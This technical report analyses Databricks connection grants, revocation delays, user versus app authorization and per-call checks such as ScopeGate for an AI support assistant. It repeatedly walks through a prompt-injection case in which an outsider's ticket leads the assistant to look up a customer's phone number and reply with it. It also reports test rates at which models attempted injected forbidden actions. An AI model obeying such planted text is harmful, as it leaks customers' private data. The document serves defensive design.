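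| Disable a program's OAuth client in Databricks | That program's sign-ins to Databricks, across the whole account | Programs that sign in another way, such as the assistant |

Revoking the assistant's grant stops both Ben and the outsider with the least disruption. Ana also loses customer lookups in the assistant, because all its users depend on the same grant.

With user authorization, Databricks checks the grant of the person making the request. Revoking Ana's grant would then stop the assistant from using `crm_conn` for her but not for other users, and revoking the assistant's grant would not affect requests that carry a user's token. But if Ana's token were missing and the code fell back to the service principal, her request would go through under the assistant's grant. A company that wants to rely on individual grants should therefore also revoke the assistant's grant.

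Replacing the token is a response to theft and doesn't stop Ben. Storing a new token in Databricks leaves the old one valid, so someone must also cancel it at the customer database.

The effect of revoking a token at the outside service depends on how the connection authenticates. With a fixed token like the one in `crm_conn`, everyone loses access until an administrator supplies another. With shared user OAuth, everyone also loses access, and the person who authorized the connection can cause this by accident. *UC HTTP Connections*, by the same practitioner, warns that the connection fails if that person leaves the company, withdraws consent or changes their password. With per-user OAuth, only the person whose token is revoked loses access. With machine-to-machine OAuth, Databricks can request another token using the stored client ID and secret, so the administrator would have to cancel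 the secret or the registered application to end access.

OAuth clients matter mainly for agents that run outside Databricks, such as coding assistants. Disabling a client cuts off everything the program does on Databricks, not just its use of one connection. But Databricks' *Govern an MCP* notes that programs set up with the Unity Gateway command-line tool use the Databricks command-line login and have no dedicated client to disable.

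Similar controls on other products have different effects. When an administrator disables an application on Exabeam, a security platform, Exabeam cancels all the application's tokens at once (*Disable Third-Party Applications for the API*). Revoking a connection in Elastic leaves the OAuth client registered, and the application can reconnect at any time (*Manage application connections*).

### Rights that survive a revoke

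REVOKE removes only privileges granted explicitly to the named person, group or service principal. If Ana moves to another department and an administrator revokes her USE CONNECTION privilege on `crm_conn`, she could still have access for any of the following reasons.

| Ana's remaining right | Why she still has access | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership of a group with USE CONNECTION | The grant belongs to the group | Removing her from the group, or revoking the group's grant |
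| ALL PRIVILEGES on the connection | It includes USE CONNECTION without a separate grant | Revoking ALL PRIVILEGES |
| ALL PRIVILEGES on the schema or catalog | It also covers the objects inside | Revoking it on the schema or catalog |
| MANAGE on the connection, schema or catalog | She can grant herself USE CONNECTION again | Revoking MANAGE where someone granted it |
| Ownership of the connection | Owners have all privileges | Transferring ownership |
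| EXECUTE on an MCP Service that uses the connection | She doesn't need USE CONNECTION to call the service | Revoking EXECUTE, or deleting the service |

Revoking MANAGE requires a separate statement because, as Microsoft documents, revoking ALL PRIVILEGES leaves it in place. Owning the schema has much the same effect as MANAGE because, according to Databricks' *Manage Unity Catalog object ownership*, schema owners can grant themselves privileges on the objects inside.

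*UC HTTP Connections* describes the creator's right to use a connection as "irrevocable" and suggests transferring ownership to a service principal. That service principal should not be the agent's, because the agent would keep its access as owner even after someone revoked its USE CONNECTION. *AI Orchestration & Tool Governance* describes a demonstration app whose own service principal must own the connection so that the app can grant and revoke access to it. Revoking USE CONNECTION would therefore not cut off an agent running under the app's service principal.

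To find the remaining rights, an administrator can query a view called CONNECTION_PRIVILEGES:

```sql
SELECT grantee, privilege_type, inherited_from
FROM information_schema.connection_privileges
WHERE connection_name = 'crm_conn';
```

The `grantee` column identifies the person, group or service principal that has the privilege. If the privilege is inherited from a schema or catalog, `inherited_from` identifies the source. Searching for Ana's name would miss a grant to her group, so the administrator also has to look up each group's members. Filtering for USE CONNECTION can also miss users who have ALL PRIVILEGES, because the Databricks API and the SHOW GRANTS command return only that entry for them, without the privileges it includes.

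Microsoft warns that the view also currently shows people with MANAGE only their own grants, although their job may be to review everyone's. They could mistake this partial list for a complete one. Until Databricks corrects this, they can see every grant by running `SHOW GRANTS ON CONNECTION crm_conn` or opening the connection's permissions page. Someone without MANAGE, READ METADATA, ownership or the metastore administrator role sees only their own grants with either method.

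### How long a revoke takes

Both practitioner guides describe revocation as immediate. This is plausible because the proxy checks the grant on every request, but a check can still use an outdated copy of the permissions. Databricks documents how to revoke a privilege but not how soon the change takes effect.

Other cloud providers document delays in their permission systems. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* explains that changes take time to travel between servers and regions, and that some may not show until cached data expires. It gives no figure, but advises customers to confirm that a change has spread before they rely on it. According to Google Cloud's *Access change propagation*, a change to an access policy typically takes two minutes but can take seven or longer. A change to a group's membership typically takes several minutes but can take hours, and removing someone is generally slower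 than adding them.

Group changes can also be slow to reach Databricks. *Granting to Groups for Databricks Unity Catalog*, from Immuta, whose software manages permissions on Databricks, reports a delay of up to five minutes. Revoking a group's grant may therefore be faster than removing a person from the group, but it affects every member.

Databricks also documents a five-minute cache for app scopes, which limit what an agent can do on a user's behalf, but this cache does not apply to connection grants. Databricks' *Authentication for agents* tells developers to wait five minutes before testing a scope change.

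Disabling an OAuth client can take even longer. Databricks' *Enable or disable partner OAuth applications* allows 30 minutes for a change to take effect. By default, a custom application's access tokens last an hour, and the refresh tokens it exchanges for new access tokens last a week. The instructions don't state that disabling the client cancels tokens it has already received.

The harm a delay allows depends on how fast the agent works. Databricks uses 60 calls a minute as its example of a limit on an MCP Service. At that rate, a five-minute delay allows up to

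60 calls per minute × 5 minutes = 300 calls.

After the administrator revoked its access, the agent could read 300 customer records if each call returned one record, or 30,000 if each call returned 100. The table applies the same rate to the documented delays.

| Change | Documented delay | Calls at 60 a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Access policy on Google Cloud, typical | 2 minutes | 120 |
| Access policy on Google Cloud, slow case | 7 minutes or longer | 420 or more |
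| Group membership on Databricks, according to Immuta | Up to 5 minutes | Up to 300 |
| OAuth client on Databricks | 30 minutes | 1,800 |

None of these figures measures how quickly REVOKE USE CONNECTION takes effect. A company can measure this by revoking a test account's grant while a program sends harmless requests under that account, and noting when the last request succeeds. The program should continue for several minutes after the first refusal, in case some servers still have the old permissions. During a real leak, an administrator who doesn't want to rely on the revocation's speed can also shut down the agent.

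### Revocable capabilities

Capabilities have a reputation for being impossible to take back, since a program that holds one can use it without anyone consulting a list. Miller and colleagues call this the "Irrevocability Myth" and count it among three common misconceptions about capability systems. The usual solution is to give out a forwarding object instead of direct access to the resource. For the customer database, it would work as follows:

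1. The database's owner creates a forwarding object that passes requests on to the database, along with a switch that can turn it off.
2. The owner gives the assistant the forwarding object and keeps the switch.
3. The assistant sends its requests to the forwarding object, which relays them and returns the results.
4. When the owner turns the switch off, the forwarding object stops relaying requests from the assistant and from any program the assistant shared it with.

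Databricks' proxy also sits between the agent and the database, and it lets an administrator cut off the agent without changing the database or its token. In both systems, a program with another route to the database keeps its access. To remove that access, the database owner in the capability system would have to know which other forwarding objects exist, and a Databricks administrator has to look for groups and inherited privileges.

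The main difference is how much a single revocation covers. The owner could create a forwarding object for each support ticket, limit it to the customer who wrote the ticket, and turn it off when Ana closes the ticket, without interrupting the assistant's other work. Revoking USE CONNECTION from `support-agent` ends all its customer lookups, so an administrator may hesitate to do it on suspicion alone.

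A single forwarding object for the whole database would still relay Ben's requests until someone turned it off.

### What revocation can't undo

Revoking the assistant's grant stops later requests but doesn't retrieve data that has already left the database. Customer 4417's phone number may still be in Ben's chat window, in the model's input for the rest of the conversation, in the assistant's logs, or in a reply to the outsider's ticket. The company can delete its own copies but not the outsider's.

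Changes the agent made to the outside system also remain after the grant is revoked. If the stored token had allowed writing, the agent's edits would stay in the customer database, and someone would have to restore any deleted records from a backup. A message the agent had posted through a Slack connection would stay up until someone deleted it, and people could already have read it.

The attacker may also have gained another way in. If the agent read a password in a support ticket, revoking its grant wouldn't change the password. If the agent had MANAGE on the connection, an attacker could have made it grant USE CONNECTION to another account, and that grant would remain. An administrator who revokes the agent's access after an attack should therefore check what the agent did while it had access.

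### Records that show when to revoke

An administrator needs to notice a problem before revoking a grant, and needs records for the check afterwards. Databricks' *Audit log reference* lists the events that the platform records. Several help to show who could reach a connection:

- `updatePermissions` records a change to the privileges on an object, including the object's name and the change.
- `updateConnection` records a change to a connection and can include its owner.
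- `createMcpService` records a new MCP Service, which might give people another way to use the connection.
- `addPrincipalToGroup` and `removePrincipalFromGroup` record changes to a group's members.

The sample query for permission changes in *AI Orchestration & Tool Governance* searches for `grantPermission` and `revokePermission` instead of the documented name, `updatePermissions`. It would miss changes logged under that name, and the empty result could be mistaken for proof that nobody had changed anything. Databricks also logs Unity Catalog events with a workspace number of 0 and puts the real number in another field, so a search limited to one workspace can miss them.

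Records of the agent's activity are more useful for noticing an attack. If the assistant looks up customers through an MCP Service, the audit log records each call as `mcpCall`, and a usage table lets an administrator count calls by tool. A jump from 40 customer lookups a day to 400 would be a good reason to revoke the grant before investigating. To see which customers the assistant looked up, the administrator needs traces, which contain each tool's inputs and results. Databricks records traces only after an administrator turns them on.

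Even a full trace of the call for customer 4417 doesn't show whether it was legitimate. Ana's and Ben's requests look the same in the customer database's log, so the assistant has to record who asked. To recognize the outsider's attack, the company would also need to know which ticket the assistant had read before the lookup and where it sent the phone number. The guide recommends using a shared request number in the audit log and the agent's traces, so that an investigator can follow one question through both.

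Such records help most against an attacker who needs many calls. The outsider needs only one lookup and one reply to get customer 4417's phone number. These would hardly change the day's count, and the agent could finish both before anyone read the log.

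## Whether per-identity grants close the path

Suppose an administrator has granted USE CONNECTION on `crm_conn` to Ana and `support-agent`, but not to Ben. It is tempting to conclude that Ben can't get customer records through the connection. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Every route to the customer database passes the grant check.
2. The identity that Databricks checks is that of the person asking.
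3. The stored credential reaches nothing that this person may not see.
4. A person who holds the grant wants the calls that the agent makes in their name.

Therefore, nobody gets data through the connection without a right to it. This follows if we ignore insiders like Ana who deliberately pass records to a friend. But each premise can be false, and careful configuration can make only some of them true.

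### Routes that skip the check

Databricks' proxy checks the grants, so the check covers only requests that go through the proxy. The customer database accepts the token in `crm_conn` from anyone who presents it. *Identity & Authorization by Resource Type* warns that without managed connections, developers may put API keys in environment variables, settings a program reads when it starts. If the company once ran the assistant that way and copied that key into `crm_conn`, anyone who can read the old settings can query the database without a grant. The company should issue a new token for the connection, store it nowhere else, and cancel the old one.

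Copies of the data are another problem. Suppose the company has indexed its old support tickets for search, including any phone numbers in them. The same guide recommends that an app search such an index under its own service principal, and notes that the search doesn't automatically filter results by user. Ben could then ask the assistant for old tickets from customer 4417 and find the phone number in one of them. This doesn't strictly refute the argument, since nothing came through `crm_conn`, but Ben still gets the number. To prevent this, the developer has to add a filter, for example on a column that lists which group may see each ticket.

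A grant on `crm_conn` also doesn't control where the data goes next. Databricks provides ready-made MCP Services for Slack, Gmail, GitHub and other applications, along with a web search tool and a sandbox for running code. According to Databricks, people with a Databricks account can call the application services by default once they have signed in to the application. An agent that can read customer records and send e-mail as Ana could therefore e-mail those records out, and changing `crm_conn` would not remove its access to e-mail. It is less clear whether data could leave through the sandbox. Databricks tells developers not to rely on it for calls to outside services, but doesn't promise that such calls will fail.

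### Whose identity Databricks checks

With app authorization, Databricks checks `support-agent`'s grant whether Ana or Ben is asking. Databricks lists calling external services as a typical use of app authorization, and querying tables as a typical use of user authorization. A developer who followed those examples would build the support assistant with app authorization, which would let Ben's request through.

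User authorization takes more steps:

1. A workspace administrator enables the feature.
2. The developer declares scopes, which here are the kinds of Databricks service that the app may use on a person's behalf.
3. When Ana first opens the app, Databricks asks her to consent to those scopes. She does this once for each app and set of scopes.
4. When Ana sends a request, Databricks adds a token for her account, limited to those scopes, in a header named `x-forwarded-access-token`.
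5. The agent's code makes its calls with that token, and Databricks checks Ana's grants.

Ben's token would arrive the same way, and the connection proxy would refuse his request because he has no grant.

The practitioner bhavink writes in *Identity Patterns for AI Applications* that application code cannot bypass Unity Catalog's permission checks. This is true of the checks themselves, but application code decides whose token to present, and a mistake there can let Ben through even when the check works correctly.

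The silent fallback to the service principal can have this effect. If the header is missing, `get_user_workspace_client()`, the helper function in Databricks' Python templates, returns a client that acts as the app instead of raising an error. Databricks then checks the permissions of `support-agent`, and Ben gets the phone number. Ana is unlikely to notice, because her lookups succeed under both identities.

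When this happens, Databricks suggests checking whether user authorization is enabled and scopes are declared. It also suggests checking whether the code creates the client when the app starts, before any user has made a request, or calls `WorkspaceClient()`, which uses the app's own credentials. The temporary test tool that Databricks recommends would reveal the fallback, but only in the version of the code that the developer tried, and a later change can bring it back.

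Revoking the assistant's own grant on `crm_conn` gives more lasting protection. The company can then tell from Ana's failed lookups when a token is missing.

Falling back to the app's credentials when a user's token is missing is a design choice. In production, AppKit, a JavaScript toolkit for the same kind of app, rejects a call meant to run as a user if that user's token is missing. Databricks' *Execution context* explains that AppKit falls back to the app's credentials only during development, and logs a warning when it does.

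When someone uses an agent through AppKit's built-in web routes, tools from AppKit's plugins run as that person, but tools the developer wrote by hand run as the service principal. If `get_customer` is handwritten, Ben can get the phone number even though the plugin tools act as him.

The user's identity can also get lost between programs. When one Databricks app calls another, the second app's proxy replaces the user's token with the first app's identity, according to *Identity & Authorization by Resource Type*. The user's e-mail address still arrives in a separate header, so the second app can identify the user as Ben. But it has to make its own calls as a service principal and apply any rule about Ben in its code. A supervisor agent on Databricks' model-serving platform, by contrast, forwards the user's token to the agents below it.

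People without Databricks accounts, such as a partner company's staff, have no personal identity to check. In the arrangement bhavink describes, they sign in through their own company, and the app exchanges that sign-in for a token belonging to a service principal for their role. All the partner's western sales staff might share one service principal. An administrator can then grant a connection to the role, but not to one person in it.

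| Situation | Identity that Databricks checks |
|---|---|
| App authorization | The app's service principal |
| User authorization, token present | The person signed in |
| User authorization with the Python helper, token missing | The app's service principal |
| AppKit plugin tool on a built-in route, token missing in production | None; AppKit refuses the call |
| AppKit tool written by hand | The app's service principal |
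| One app calling another | The calling app's service principal |
| Partner's employee without a Databricks account | The service principal for that person's role |

Even a personal token identifies an account rather than the person using it. The Decentralized Identity Foundation describes how access lists encourage people to share accounts. Bob wants Carol to read a file, but only its owner, Alice, can add her to the list. If Alice is away, Bob will probably lend Carol his login. Ana might do the same for Ben if he had to wait days for an administrator.

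### What the stored credential can reach

Ana's grant lets her use the stored token, which can read every customer record. This causes no trouble in the example because she is allowed to see every record, but many companies divide their customers among staff.

Suppose there are 10,000 customers. Ana may see 6,000 of them and her colleague Cleo may see 5,000, with 1,000 in common. Both hold the grant. Let *T* be the set of records that the token can read, and *V*(*h*) the set that a grant holder *h* may see. For the premise to be true,

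*T* ⊆ *V*(*h*) for every holder *h*.

*T* can then contain at most the 1,000 records that both may see. But for Ana and Cleo to do their jobs through the connection, *T* has to contain all 10,000 records that at least one of them may see (6,000 + 5,000 − 1,000). A single shared token can't meet both requirements.

The premise can also become false without any change to the token. If an administrator grants the connection to a trainee who may see only 200 records, the trainee can read all 10,000. If the database can issue tokens limited to one team's customers, the company could create a separate connection for each team. This works for a few teams whose customers rarely change.

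With per-user credentials, each holder has a separate token, and the condition becomes *T*(*h*) ⊆ *V*(*h*). The customer database can enforce this with its own permissions, which may already exist. Databricks recommends this mode for connections to outside MCP servers because agents then see only what the user may see.

Per-user credentials need user authorization to work as intended. Databricks stores each outside token under the identity of the person who signed in. If the agent calls as `support-agent`, Databricks presumably would not use the token stored for Ana or Ben, so the silent fallback would probably cause an error instead of a leak, unless someone had signed in to the database on behalf of `support-agent`.

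### Calls that nobody asked for

Suppose the company has cancelled stray keys, made user authorization work, and given each person their own credential for the customer database. The attack in the outsider's ticket can still succeed when Ana asks for a summary, because the lookup carries her token and she is allowed to see the record.

According to SC Media, identity checks establish "who is making this request?" and not "did anyone ask for this?" Ana's consent doesn't show that anyone asked for the request either, because she agreed to the app and its scopes, perhaps months before anyone wrote the ticket. According to bhavink, the forwarded token lasts an hour, and during that time it works whether or not she wants the call.

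The log can also mislead an investigator. With user authorization, each action is logged under a person's name, which is an advantage, but here the outsider's lookup is logged under Ana's. With app authorization, the log would contain only `support-agent`, which is vaguer but doesn't point to the wrong employee.

A company that switches from app to user authorization to stop Ben may let an outsider steal more data through an injected instruction. The service principal has only the permissions granted for its work, while Ana may also have access to tables of refunds or staff schedules. Scopes limit the agent to certain kinds of service, such as SQL queries, but not to certain tables, so an agent with a general query tool can read any table Ana can read.

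### The eight cases

The cases differ in who is signed in, which authorization mode the assistant uses, and whether a ticket contains the outsider's text. We assume that Ana and `support-agent` hold the grant, Ben doesn't, `crm_conn` uses its shared token, user authorization works, and no token goes missing. The signed-in person asks for customer 4417's phone number when no ticket contains the outsider's text, and for a summary of the tickets when one does. In the latter case, the model follows the outsider's instructions, and the assistant can reply to the outsider.

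| Signed in | Mode | Injected text | Grant checked | Result | Does the grant stop a leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | App | No | `support-agent` | Ana gets a number she may see | There is no leak |
| Ana | App | Yes | `support-agent` | The outsider gets the number | No |
| Ana | User | No | Ana | Ana gets a number she may see | There is no leak |
| Ana | User | Yes | Ana | The outsider gets the number | No |
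| Ben | App | No | `support-agent` | Ben gets the number | No |
| Ben | App | Yes | `support-agent` | The outsider gets the number | No |
| Ben | User | No | Ben | Databricks refuses | Yes |
| Ben | User | Yes | Ben | Databricks refuses | Yes |

Six of the eight cases could produce a leak, and the grant stops two of them. Both require user authorization and have Ben signed in. These counts don't show how likely a leak is, because models often don't follow injected text and some kinds of request are far more common than others.

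The pattern arises because the check considers only one identity and one connection. With app authorization, the pair is (`support-agent`, `crm_conn`) in all four cases, so Databricks must either allow all four or refuse all four. With user authorization, the pair is (Ana, `crm_conn`) in two cases and (Ben, `crm_conn`) in the other two, so Databricks can distinguish Ana from Ben, but not Ana's question from the outsider's. No arrangement of grants can change this, because the inputs to the check are the same for both.

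The grant stops the injected text when Ben is signed in, but this also helps less than it seems to, because the outsider's attack doesn't depend on Ben. Ana is the person most likely to have the assistant open this ticket, since reading tickets is her job.

The two cases where Ben is refused become leaks if a token is missing, the Python helper falls back to `support-agent`, and that account still has its grant. Replacing the shared token with per-user credentials adds a second refusal for Ben under user authorization, but it doesn't help when Ana is signed in and the ticket contains injected text.

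A company that has to keep app authorization can still stop Ben by controlling who may open the app. Databricks has a separate permission for this, CAN USE, and advises granting it only to people approved to run the app. Ben uses the assistant for other things, so the company would need one app with customer lookups for support staff and another without them for everyone else. Two apps can't share a service principal, so only the support app's service principal would need a grant on `crm_conn`. The attack in the outsider's ticket would still work when Ana opened the ticket in the support app.

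### From USE CONNECTION to EXECUTE

In February 2026, Databricks' *Use external MCP servers* told administrators to grant USE CONNECTION to whoever needed to use an MCP server's connection. By July, Databricks was telling them not to grant it to ordinary users, and to give those users EXECUTE on an MCP Service instead.

An administrator can set up an MCP Service to offer only some of a server's tools, and can attach policies that allow or refuse individual calls. These limits apply only to calls that go through the service. Suppose `crm_conn` connects to an MCP server with two tools, `get_customer` and `delete_customer`, and the administrator's MCP Service offers only `get_customer`. If Ana holds USE CONNECTION, she can call `delete_customer` directly through the connection, and the call will succeed if the stored token allows deletion. If she can also create services in some schema, she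 can register a second MCP Service on the same connection with both tools. More recent guidance from Databricks reserves USE CONNECTION for administrators and the people who set up MCP Services.

EXECUTE is still a grant to an identity, and one grant covers all the tools the service offers. Replacing USE CONNECTION with EXECUTE in the eight cases would change none of the results. EXECUTE helps by forcing users' calls through a route where Databricks can run further checks.

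That benefit depends on removing the old grants. A company that followed the February instructions may have given USE CONNECTION to whole teams. Creating an MCP Service doesn't revoke those grants, so each holder can still bypass the service.

An app's configuration file can give an agent access to a connection but not to an MCP Service, so someone has to grant EXECUTE separately. Databricks warns that its validation command doesn't detect when this grant is missing, so the agent deploys normally and fails on its first call. A developer in a hurry might then go back to the older USE CONNECTION privilege to get the agent working.

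For ordinary web interfaces, USE CONNECTION remains the relevant privilege. Databricks requires it for every request through the connection proxy, and Databricks lets companies register only MCP servers as MCP Services. The support assistant's customer database has an ordinary web interface, so the company has to choose who holds USE CONNECTION on `crm_conn`:

- If only `support-agent` holds it, Ana can reach the database only through the assistant's tools, with whatever limits the developer built into them. But Databricks can't distinguish her from Ben.
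- If Ana holds it and the assistant uses user authorization, Databricks can refuse Ben. But Ana can also use the connection from her own programs, where the limits in the assistant's tools don't apply.

The company could avoid this choice by building an MCP server in front of the database and registering it as an MCP Service. Ana would then need only EXECUTE, and Databricks could still refuse Ben. The company would have more software to maintain, and the new server would also need to handle identities correctly.

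### The capability school's objection

Supporters of capabilities would say that the eight cases show a flaw in identity checks generally, not a gap in one product. Close argued in *ACLs Don't* that the sender's identity is not enough information once more than two parties are involved. Miller and colleagues blame the separation of a resource's name from the permission to use it, and they also object that the identities are too coarse. Administrators must be able to keep the names on an access list up to date, so in practice it lists user accounts rather than individual runs of a program. A capability system can give each run its own permissions. Databricks treats Ana's assistant as the same user when it summarizes tickets and when it looks up a customer, although only the lookup requires access to customer records.

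In a capability design, Ana would start the summary by giving the assistant capabilities for only the morning's tickets. The outsider's ticket could contain the number 4417, but a number is not a capability, so the assistant could not open the record. This would stop the leak in the case where user authorization and per-user credentials both fail.

In the March 2026 thread that Miller started, his coauthor Jonathan Shapiro complained that even most of the security community doesn't understand this problem. Another participant, Matt Rice, wrote that deputies should not use their authority on behalf of others, and that users' actions should supply the users' own authority. Alan Karp objected to the alternative of having the deputy look up what the requester is allowed to do. He wrote that in many situations, letting the deputy know this could violate company policy or even the law, and gave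 the American health privacy law HIPAA as an example.

User authorization with per-user credentials partly meets these objections. Ben's request would reach the customer database with Ben's own authority, as Rice wanted. The assistant wouldn't need to check Ben's permissions, because the database would do so. An identity check can therefore protect against Ben as well as a capability can.

The best argument that per-identity grants don't stop an outsider comes from Rajani and colleagues, who proved that capabilities don't stop an attacker who influences how a deputy uses a reference it already has. Suppose Ana asks which customers with late deliveries have no phone number on file. The assistant can't know which records it needs until it has searched, so she has to give it access to all the records. A ticket it reads along the way could then influence which record it opens and what it writes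 in a reply. The assistant is in the same position as the deputy in the proofs, although the proofs cover only writing.

The objection is therefore right about USE CONNECTION, which can't distinguish one task from another. But the protection in the ticket summary came from deciding beforehand that the task needed no customer records, and nobody can decide as precisely what an open-ended request will need.

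Karp and Miller's exchange in the thread also suggests that the two approaches are closer than they seem from the argument. Karp pointed out that some certificate systems, such as Macaroons, list the permissions someone has passed on and identify the resource. Miller replied that Macaroons are closer to capabilities than to access lists. If Ana asked for one customer's phone number, such a certificate could allow reading only that customer's record. But the customer database would have to verify the certificate, which a database that accepts only one fixed token can't do.

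## Checks on each tool call

A connection grant can't stop the outsider's ticket from making the assistant look up customer 4417 for Ana, even with user authorization and per-user credentials, because Ana is allowed to see the record and use the connection. To refuse that call, a program has to check the tool, the values the model supplied and, ideally, where those values came from.

### Exposing a tool and authorizing a call

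Most agent software already limits which tools a model can name. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, calls this capability gating, though it has little to do with the capabilities that Hardy wanted. Capability gating controls whether the agent has `get_customer` at all, while per-call authorization controls whether this call, with customer number 4417, may run for this person now. Checking that the customer number is a whole number doesn't show that the call is authorized, because all customer numbers are whole numbers.

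Quarkslab's fix for its medical assistant, which compared the requested patient number with the signed-in patient's, was a per-call authorization check. Mellafe Zuvic looked for a general check of this kind in the public code of three sets of tools for building agents:

- LangChain and its companion LangGraph find the tool that the model named, usually check that the inputs have the right form, and run it.
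- LlamaIndex checks that the tool exists and passes it the model's values.
- The Stripe Agent Toolkit, from a payments company, lets a developer list the permitted actions and use an API key with limited permissions. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, the customer and other values as the model wrote them.

By default, none of them checks the values against a policy and refuses calls that don't match. Developers can add such a check, and LangChain has an optional step for human approval. Mellafe Zuvic read particular versions of the code, did not test any live service and reports no specific vulnerability. Stripe's servers may also make checks that aren't in its public code.

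### One call through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic also wrote ScopeGate, a program between the model and the tools that uses fixed rules to allow or refuse each call. The table shows the lookup of customer 4417 at each of its five stages.

| Stage | What must be true | `get_customer`, 4417 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists the tool | Passes, because the assistant needs this tool |
| Authorization | Each restricted value is on a list of allowed values | Depends on the list of customers |
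| Money ceiling | A payment is a finite number between zero and a set limit | Doesn't apply to a lookup |
| Idempotency | An action that changes something carries a trusted key, so that a repeat is recognizable | Doesn't apply to a lookup |
| Default deny | The call has passed every stage without an error | Runs only if 4417 is on the list |

Whether the check stops the attack depends on the list in the second stage. If the list contains all the customers Ana may see, the call passes and the outsider gets the number. If the company's code gives each task its own list, the list for a ticket summary can be empty, and ScopeGate refuses the lookup. The policy must come from data that no model has written, and it must not change during the conversation. Otherwise the planted text that corrupts the call could also corrupt the list.

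Lists can also stop Ben, even when the assistant acts under its own service principal, because the assistant has the signed-in user's identity. ScopeGate's published procedure uses session information only to find the idempotency key, so the assistant would have to load a separate policy for each person.

Some tasks do need customer records. If Ana asks the assistant to answer the morning's tickets, the list has to include the customers who wrote them. If customer 4417 is one of them, the lookup the outsider wants would pass. The assistant would then call a reply tool with the outsider's ticket number, which is also on the list, and reply text containing the phone number. A list of allowed values can't cover free text, so this call would pass too.

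If someone leaves an entry out of a list of allowed values, ScopeGate blocks a legitimate call, whereas an omission from the list of forbidden files that Hardy rejected would have exposed a file. The main drawback is that someone has to write the lists, and work stops when they are out of date.

SC Media's *After the identity fix* (2026) proposes another way to tie a call to a task. When Ana makes a request, the agent's ordinary code, not the model, signs a record of the request and the operation it requires. The tool refuses any call that doesn't match the signed operation. This would work for a ticket summary, which involves only reading tickets. For a request such as "deal with this ticket", somebody would first have to decide which operations it covers, and the proposal includes no method for doing so.

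### What the ScopeGate tests measured

Per-call authorization matters more if models often attempt harmful calls. In a companion test of 27 models in a closed environment, Mellafe Zuvic planted text that presented a forbidden action as a necessary step in the user's task. The 12 low-cost models attempted the action at a mean rate of 0.603, and the 15 flagship models at a mean rate of 0.189. These rates measure attempts, not successful thefts.

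Rates varied widely between individual models. GPT-4o mini attempted the action every time, Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, and some flagship models had high rates. Mellafe Zuvic gives no margin of error for the two averages, and grouped the models by price and suitability for heavy use without knowing which ones companies run. The wording of the attack also mattered. In a separate comparison, GLM-4.7 attempted the action in 28 percent of cases when the planted text was crude and in all cases when it fitted the task.

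To test the defense, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's default code made the change in a simulated shop. With ScopeGate in place, the same call failed at the authorization stage because the policy listed only the merchant's real account. Three further tests followed:

- ScopeGate allowed none of 48 prepared attacks, which included lookalike letters, invisible characters and misspelled tool names.
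- A model acting as the attacker made 40 attempts and received the reason for each refusal. Of these, 29 were unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate allowed none of them. Nine others were malformed and two were harmless.
- ScopeGate refused none of ten legitimate calls.

The zeros are not very surprising, because an attacker can't use persuasion to make a simple comparison accept an account that isn't on the list. The tests mainly search for programming errors, and they found one. An early version accepted "not a number", a special value for undefined results, as a payment amount because that value is not greater than any limit.

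The test of legitimate calls is too small to show how much work ScopeGate would disrupt. If it wrongly refused one legitimate call in five, ten in a row would still pass about 11 percent of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11). Mellafe Zuvic says the results apply only to these attacks and this number of attempts, and that ScopeGate does not prevent prompt injection or control what the model writes to the user.

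Progent, a different system, also checks each call's tool and values against rules. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks on an agent with Progent succeeded 4.2 percent of the time, and 2.6 percent when the attacker adapted to the defense. In earlier work, adaptive attackers raised the success rate against defenses that rely on the model itself from near zero to over 90 percent. The Progent result is preliminary and rests on three runs, but it is consistent with the idea that rules outside the model are harder for adaptive attackers to defeat.

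### Tool selection on Databricks

Databricks offers both kinds of control for MCP Services, so the support assistant could use them only if it reached the customer database through an MCP server.

With tool selection, an administrator chooses which of a server's tools the service offers, by exact name or by a prefix such as `get_*`. The other tools disappear from the `tools/list` reply, and calls to them fail. Removing `delete_customer` protects the records from deletion by Ben, by the outsider's text and by Ana's own mistakes. Tool selection doesn't protect customer 4417's phone number, because the assistant needs `get_customer` and the administrator therefore has to keep it available.

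By default, a newly registered service offers every tool on the server, and an empty selection list also selects every tool. If someone has to review new tools first, Databricks advises keeping the option that adds them automatically turned off. Patterns that exclude tools, such as `!delete_*`, don't work.

### Service policies

A service policy checks a single call before it runs, or its result afterwards. According to Databricks' *Service policies for AI securables*, the policy can allow the call, deny it or, on an MCP Service, hold it until the user approves. These policies are in beta, and a workspace administrator can turn them on or off.

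One of Databricks' examples concerns `push_files`, a tool that writes files to a code repository. The policy denies a call if all of the following are true:

- The call has not run yet.
- The tool is `push_files`.
- The agent is acting on behalf of a user.
- The agent's OAuth client ID is the one the administrator entered.

It allows everything else. Because of the third condition, the rule doesn't apply when the agent makes the call under its own service principal, so the files go through. Another version in Databricks' *Custom guardrail examples* lists the approved agents and denies `push_files` to all others, including those without a client ID, but it too covers only calls on behalf of a user. A company that uses app authorization would need a different rule.

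Policies can also check a tool's argument values. One example policy refuses any call that names the repository `prod-infra`. A similar rule could limit `get_customer` to certain customer numbers depending on who is calling, because Databricks' *Service policy function reference* lists both the arguments and the caller's identity among the fields a policy can read. With user authorization, Databricks could then let Ana and Cleo see different customers through one shared token.

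Such a rule is awkward to maintain. Policies written in SQL can't contain subqueries, so they can't look up Ana's customers in a table. The administrator would have to write the numbers into the rule. A policy written in Python can call another service to look them up, but Databricks offers Python policies only in some regions.

If a policy contains an error or takes too long, Databricks denies the call. This is safer than letting it through, but a faulty policy can stop the assistant altogether. Before enforcing a policy, administrators can run it in a mode that only records its decisions. They also need to be careful when adding a policy through the API, because an update replaces the service's whole list of policies and can silently remove existing ones.

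Databricks supplies a ready-made GitHub policy that blocks every tool that writes. Databricks' *Tutorial* on coding agents shows an administrator turning it on with one setting. The policy would have stopped the leak that Invariant Labs demonstrated, because the agent published the private data by creating a pull request. However, it also prevents the agent from creating any pull requests, including the ones its user wants.

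None of these rules separates Ana's own question from the outsider's ticket. The lookup of customer 4417 contains the same values in both cases, so a fixed rule treats them alike. A policy on an MCP Service checks one call or one result at a time, and Databricks keeps no record of the conversation between requests, so an administrator can't write a rule that blocks an agent's other tools after the agent has read something sensitive.

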